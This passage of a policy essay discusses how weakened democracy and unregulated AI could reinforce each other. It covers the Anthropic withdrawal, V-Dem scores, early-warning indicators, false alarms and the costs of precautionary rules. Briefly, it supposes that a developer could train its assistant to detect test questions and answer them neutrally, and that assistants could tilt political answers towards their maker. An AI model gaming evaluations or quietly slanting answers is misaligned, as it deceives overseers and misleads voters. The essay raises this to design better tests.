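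As a result, the government can examine a product before release and keep it off the market, a stronger regulatory power than any in California's or New York's law. But the executive branch has wide discretion in using this power, because the government has published no standard that companies must meet. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it treats all companies alike. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when the government made it withdraw its models. Without the criteria and test results, outsiders can't tell whether the government acted because the models were unusually dangerous or because the administration disliked the company.

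There is a reasonable case for some discretion. Developers release new models every few months, and the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, far less time than Congress needs to pass a law. Publishing every detail of a security test could also help people who want to misuse a model. But neither is a reason for the government to withhold the general standard, the appeals procedure, or a list of the companies taking part.

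The episode does not fit the feedback loop neatly, because a developer faced a severe constraint even though Congress had passed no comprehensive law on advanced models. But voters and legislators had little say in the decision. An administration with this power could protect the public from a dangerous model, or reward friends and punish critics, as Hungary's government did.

The midterms have given Congress a better chance to check how the executive uses this power. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the new Democratic majorities can investigate the administration and bargain over its spending. They could demand the testing criteria even if Trump opposed a new law. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but the day after the election he expected Democrats to have at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most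 bills need 60 votes there if a minority is determined to block them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Any AI law passed before 2029 will therefore probably need Republican votes and Trump's signature.

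## Early indicators and when to act on them

A country would need several electoral cycles to learn that AI regulation was disabled rather than slow. Early indicators, which are measurable signs that a link in the feedback loop between weakened democracy and unregulated AI is strengthening, could warn it while legislatures and regulators can still respond. Few of these indicators are measured regularly and all would produce false alarms, so a government also has to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts.

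### What to measure

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, already publishes broad measures of the second link, including yearly scores for 179 countries on media censorship and parliament's oversight of the government. Researchers would have to build most of the other measures below from surveys, tests and public records.

| Link | What to measure | Source | How often | Worrying reading |
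|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI concentrates influence | Share of voters who get most of their news through one company's AI | News surveys such as Pew's | Yearly | One company passes 30% |
| 1. AI concentrates influence | Unannounced changes in assistants' political answers | A fixed set of questions that outsiders put to every large assistant | Weekly | Answers about AI rules move towards the maker's position while rivals' answers stay the same |
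| 2. An institution weakens | Free expression and the legislature's checks on the government | V-Dem | Yearly | A fall larger than the margin of error, two years running |
| 2. An institution weakens | Arrests and visa actions against critics whom AI helped to identify | Court files and freedom of information requests | Quarterly | Cases rise, and the people most at risk protest or publish less |
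| 3. Developers face less constraint | Gap between public support and enacted rules | Polls on specific measures, compared with legislative records | Each legislative session | A rule with 60% support gets no vote for a full term, while equally popular rules for other industries pass |
| 3. Developers face less constraint | Regulators' access to models before release | Reports by regulators and developers | Each major release | A developer refuses access and nothing happens to it |
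| 4. Developers' gains return as influence | Lawmakers who drop AI bills after a threat of campaign spending | Bill records, campaign filings and confidential interviews | Each legislative session | Sponsors drop AI bills more often than similar bills on other subjects |

The cut-offs are judgement calls. The 30% figure comes from Prat's more cautious estimate of media power, in which 91% of an audience cannot be persuaded. On that estimate, a company with 30% of voters' attention could overturn a lead of about 3 percentage points, enough to decide many close elections.

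In Halden's country, the evidence that the loop was closing would be a sequence of changes rather than any single reading: the assistant passes 30%, its answers about the testing bill shift, coverage of Halden shrinks, parliament makes the tests voluntary, and Halden's political spending rises. Researchers would then have to check countries where few people use Halden's assistant. If parliaments there were also weakening their bills, the cause would probably be something else.

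V-Dem's scores are the only indicator that is ready to use. Pew's figure for Americans who get election information from chatbots isn't broken down by company. The tests of political answers described earlier, such as those on Grok, were one-off studies. Court files contain individual cases of surveillance, but counting them would miss any agency that hid its use of AI. There are many polls on AI rules, but most are about regulation in general. The American government has not released the terms on which it tests models. Bills and campaign filings are public, but they would not show threats that lobbyists made in private.

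Companies and governments can also learn to evade an indicator. Researchers once looked for election fraud by checking whether certain digits appeared too often in the official results. After they published the method, an official faking results could choose the digits at random. Halden could likewise train its assistant to recognise the test questions and answer them neutrally, so testers would need to keep some questions secret and change them often.

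A list of warning signs can mislead if it records only damage to democracy and leaves out resistance. According to the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2024), data on individual events are good for seeing how erosion and resistance happen in practice, while expert scores are better for trends. The consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) has categories for occasions when courts, legislatures, regional governments or civil servants checked the executive. Suppose a government tries to stop five newspaper investigations into AI contracts. A count of attacks on the press would be the same whether judges blocked all five attempts or nobody challenged them, but the country would be in a very different position.

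### How V-Dem scores democracies

V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions about subjects they know well, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, rather than giving a country one overall mark. They usually choose one of four or five defined levels, and five or more experts typically answer each question. A statistical model allows for some experts being stricter than others and gives less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

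V-Dem combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, the right to vote, free expression and freedom of association. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the government.

The latest scores describe each country on 31 December 2025. The United States fell further than any other country that year:

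| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 to 0.79 |

The ranges are 68% credibility intervals, which means V-Dem estimates about a two-in-three chance that each one contains the true value. The fall in the Liberal Democracy Index was the largest in a single year in American history. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores V-Dem has for all countries since 1789 involved a larger drop.

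*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) traces most of the American decline to weaker checks on the president and less freedom of expression. The score for legislative checks fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while that for judicial checks fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. V-Dem rates elections only in years when they are held, so the election scores still rely on the 2024 election. The midterms that gave Democrats control of Congress will first count in the next edition.

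A government can learn little about the feedback loop from these numbers. The report attributes the decline to actions by the president, such as dismissing independent inspectors at 17 or more agencies, and to inaction by Congress. None of this required AI. The decline also happened in the same year that California and New York passed their laws on advanced AI models. So the second link can weaken badly at the national level without the third following, at least for a while, if regional governments can still make rules.

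The same data also support different headlines. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that are becoming less democratic and warn that the average person now has about as much democracy as in 1978. V-Dem's steering committee points out that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Both statements are correct. The 1978 comparison weights countries by population, so India counts far more than Denmark. If every country counts equally, the average level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995.

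### Whether the experts are too pessimistic

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the American political scientists Little and Meng challenged the evidence that democracy is declining worldwide. They worried that news about places like Hungary had made experts gloomier about democracy everywhere, so they looked instead at facts that need little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, how large their majorities are, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in prison.

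Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had, if anything, shrunk. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed. Little and Meng accepted that leaders might have switched to subtler methods that these measures miss. But they argued that most such methods are meant to keep leaders in office, so if they were spreading and working, ruling parties should be losing less often.

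Ten political scientists, several of them leading members of the V-Dem project, replied. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, tested for the effects that general pessimism should have:

- It should lower scores nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined and 11 clearly improved, while more than 100 showed no clear change.
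- It should affect every subject. Scores for free expression often fell, but those for the conduct of elections seldom did.
- It should lead experts to decide that their older ratings were too generous. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had revised any earlier score since 2019, and the revisions did not lean towards pessimism.

They also argued that supposedly objective data involve plenty of judgement. In one widely used set of election data, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on some questions. A fact can also be easy to check and still be a poor measure of democracy, such as whether a country's official name includes the word "democratic", as North Korea's does.

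*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply from the monitoring group Freedom House, attributes the disagreement to the range of things each side measures. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* is closer to the critics' view. It questions V-Dem's finding of a decline in Ukraine under a new government that held fairly free elections and did not arrest opposition leaders. In a later article, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng said they had wanted to start a debate about measurement, not to settle the question.

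V-Dem's defenders have the better case against the claim that experts have become gloomier about every country, but their tests are less able to rule out a bias confined to a few countries that are constantly in the news. If all the experts on the United States became stricter in the same year, most other countries' scores would stay the same, and V-Dem's statistical model, as Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge, would not directly correct the error. A fall in an expert score is therefore more convincing when something countable changes with it, such as the number of investigations that Congress opens.

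Neither approach would detect the problem in Halden's country, where ruling parties could keep losing elections and journalists could stay out of prison while one parliament after another left the tests voluntary. The table therefore includes measures specific to AI, even though the data for them are much worse.

### Why most alarms would be false

An indicator can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the time, because the event it is looking for is rare. Suppose the loop starts to close in 3% of countries each year. Suppose also that an indicator detects 80% of these cases and wrongly sounds an alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 yearly readings:

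| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop closing | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Loop not closing | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

About 20% of the alarms (24 of 121) are correct. The indicator is more reliable when it gives no alarm, since fewer than 1% of the countries without one are in trouble.

Nobody knows how often the loop closes, but 3% is realistic for related events. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* predicts adverse regime transitions, in which a country drops to a less democratic type of government. Since 1970, between 1.4% and 10% of countries have had one each year. With the same indicator, about 10% of alarms would be right at the low end of that range and 47% at the high end. Real forecasts are also hard to act on because most countries have similar scores. In an example from *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, also by V-Dem, a 10% risk of a transition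 over two years counts as high because three quarters of the model's scores lie between 3.8% and 5.6%. Even so, nine out of ten countries with that score should avoid one.

Requiring two indicators to agree would help if their errors were unrelated. The pair would miss 11 of the 30 real cases instead of 6, but it would give a false alarm in only 1% of the others, so about two thirds of alarms would be right. In practice, errors often coincide. A wave of frightening news stories could make V-Dem's experts rate more strictly and also lead reporters to find more AI-related arrests, so both indicators would rise with no underlying change. Indicators from different links and different kinds of source, such as a survey and a set of court files, are less likely to be wrong at the same time.

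A forecast that democracy is unlikely to break down can mislead, because it doesn't cover lesser damage. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used historical data to estimate that American democracy was extremely unlikely to break down. It hasn't broken down, and the opposition won the 2026 midterms. But between the forecast and those elections, V-Dem recorded its largest one-year decline in democracy for the country. A legislature can lose its ability to regulate one industry long before democracy breaks down completely.

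### The cost of waiting

The risk of false alarms is a reason to wait for better evidence, but waiting can make a technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. When a technology is new, a government can still easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses have organised themselves around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The feedback loop would make the dilemma worse, because the legislature would also be weaker by then.

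Acemoglu thought that promoting competition might not be enough to contain AI's harms, and proposed a "precautionary regulatory principle". Under this principle, where AI could make its own harms harder to correct later, governments should regulate early and slow its use, even before they have proof of harm. This covers systems that monitor protesters or choose people's news. It gives no reason to slow an AI that looks for new antibiotics, because a mistake there would not reduce parliament's ability to respond.

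Suppose early rules would cause a country a loss of 2 units, through lost products and paperwork, and would certainly prevent the loop from closing. Closure would cause a loss of 100 units. If the chance of closure is 5%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 units, so the early rules are better. At a 2% chance, the two options are equal.

A third option is to wait for an alarm and pay the 2 units only then. With the indicator described above, this is cheap as long as late action works:

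| Chance that the loop closes | Never act | Act early | Wait for an alarm; late action always works | Wait for an alarm; late action works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

At 5%, the loss from waiting is 1.3 if late rules work as well as early ones, and most of that loss comes from the cases the indicator misses. If late rules work only half the time, the loss rises to 3.3 and early action is better. Waiting is better if late rules work more than about 82% of the time, and much of the disagreement about precaution is about how often they would work.

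The example also shows that a government can sensibly act on an alarm that is probably false. If an alarm has a 20% chance of being right, ignoring it has an expected cost of 20, while responding costs 2. If responding cost 30, the government would need better evidence before acting.

All these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If early rules prevented only 60% of closures, the total loss from acting early at a 5% risk would be 4, and waiting would be better even if late action worked only half the time. Anyone can also justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. If the loss from closure were 10,000 instead of 100, a risk of one in 5,000 would justify early rules. People who argue for precaution should therefore estimate the losses their rules would cause as carefully as the danger.

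### What early rules could cost

AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, lists common objections to precaution: it can distort regulators' priorities, stifle innovation and give governments an excuse to protect favoured companies. A small developer may be unable to afford the lawyers and tests that Halden can easily pay for. Early rules could then leave Halden with fewer rivals and a larger share of people's news, which would strengthen the first link. California's exemption for smaller companies is one way to avoid this. AEI prefers rules for specific uses of AI to general ones, which partly fits Acemoglu's principle, since that also singles out certain uses.

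The effect on innovation can be large. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Some of the abandoned implants might have been dangerous, so the loss of useful treatments may have been smaller. But patients who would have benefited from the others probably never learned about them, so they had no reason to complain to a legislator.

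Gans raises a deeper problem for precaution. If regulators learn about AI's harms mainly by watching people use it, slowing its use also slows the learning. It could then be better to adopt AI faster and fix problems as they appear, especially if products that turn out badly are easy to withdraw. The argument is strong for most uses of AI.

The argument for releasing AI products and learning from their use is weaker when those products could undermine democracy's ability to regulate AI, because it assumes that someone will still be able to withdraw them. A trial in a few places could still teach officials much of what a full release would. If one region used an automated system to answer citizens' complaints for two years and the others didn't, officials would learn what went wrong while most of the country's institutions stayed as they were.

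### Powers that a backsliding government could misuse

A rule meant to protect democracy from AI developers also gives power to whoever enforces it. If the government is itself weakening democracy, such a rule could do more harm than good. In the example above, suppose that early rules prevent the original loop but give the government a new tool against its critics, which creates a separate 3% chance of an equally bad outcome. The total expected harm from the rules is then 2 plus 3, the same as from doing nothing.

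Rules differ greatly in this respect:

| Rule | What a hostile government could do with it | Ease of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety plans and test results | Little, if all developers must publish the same things | Low |
| Injured people can sue developers | Little, unless it controls the courts | Low |
| Developers report serious incidents to a regulator | Leak or act on only the reports that embarrass its critics | Medium |
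| Outside laboratories test models against a published standard | Approve only friendly laboratories, or write the standard to exclude one company | Medium |
| Developers need a government licence for each release | Delay a licence until the developer does it a favour | High |
| Ministers can withdraw a model in an emergency | Remove a critic's model and keep the evidence secret | High |
| Assistants may not give "biased" political answers | Decide which answers count as biased, including answers about itself | Very high |

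A rule is easier to abuse when ministers decide each case themselves and nobody else can see their reasons. The last rule in the table is the most tempting response to an assistant like Halden's, but probably the worst, because it would let a government order every assistant in the country to describe the government's record favourably. A requirement to publish an assistant's instructions, or to let outsiders test its answers, would address the same problem without letting ministers choose what it says.

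The rules that are hardest to abuse also do the least in an emergency. Publishing a test result doesn't stop the release of a model that could help someone attack a power grid. A government may need the power to stop such a release within hours, but the law can limit that power. For example, it could make a withdrawal order expire after 14 days unless a judge extends it, and require the government to name the published standard that the model failed. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it had published no such standard.

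V-Dem's scores could help lawmakers choose between safeguards. In the United States, the score for legislative checks fell four times as far as the score for judicial checks in 2025. On that evidence, requiring a judge's approval would have offered more protection that year than requiring a report to a congressional committee. Reporting to a legislative committee could be the better safeguard in a country like Hungary under Orbán, where the government had filled the courts with loyalists.

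Even without a new AI law, the government could abuse the powers it already has. It used existing export controls against Anthropic, and it could do the same to another developer. A new law can reduce the risk of abuse if it replaces broad powers like these with narrower ones that a court can review. The law would have to state explicitly that it replaces them, or ministers could keep using whichever power had fewer limits.

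### Strengthening institutions instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would instead put most of the effort into institutional reform and resilience, which means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They criticise both those who expect AI to sweep every institution aside and those who want to keep institutions exactly as they are, though they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

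They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, rules for a handful of leading developers can't prevent all harmful uses, so society needs to be able to cope with some of them.

Resilience could weaken the feedback loop at its second link, although their article does not discuss the loop. Halden's country could fund local reporting, hire engineers for its regulator, and protect judges from dismissal. Each of these would lower the loop gain whether the pressure came from Halden, the government, or no particular actor. None would give ministers a say over what a chatbot tells people, although a government that paid for journalism could try to influence the coverage, as Hungary's did with state advertising.

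Resilience is useful even if the alarm is false. Suppose a programme costs 2 units but brings 1.5 units of other benefits, such as better reporting on hospitals and less corruption. Its net cost is then 0.5 units. If closure would be a loss of 100 units and the programme were certain to prevent it, the programme would break even at a 0.5% risk of closure instead of 2%.

Strengthening institutions probably wouldn't work perfectly, and it would be slow. A regulator can take years to train good staff. A legislature also has to approve and fund the reforms, so a country that waits too long may find that the institutions it wants to strengthen can no longer agree to change. Early rules can protect those institutions while they improve, which is close to what Kapoor and colleagues mean by buying time.

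### Deciding the response in advance

A legislature can avoid part of the Collingridge dilemma by voting now on what will happen later. Parliament in Halden's country could pass a law saying that if any company's assistant becomes the main news source for 30% of adults, outsiders may test its political answers every month and publish the results. The law would impose almost no burden until then. Testing would then begin automatically, so a parliament that was by then worse informed would not need to find a majority for it. In the earlier example, this would reduce the loss from waiting at a 5% risk from 3.3 towards 1.3, because the late response would be more likely to work.

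A trigger like this suits responses that are cheap and easy to undo, such as compulsory testing, because most alarms will be false. Breaking up a company is hard to undo, so parliament should debate that separately, using whatever the tests have found.

The law would also need someone trustworthy to measure the share. A minister who could choose the survey might pick one that kept the measured share just below 30% for years. An independent statistics office could run the survey instead, using questions published in advance, and newspapers or rival companies could have the right to go to court if the office stopped. A later government could still repeal the law, but it would have to hold a public vote to do so, possibly just as Halden was approaching 30%, and voters would at least have a chance to notice.
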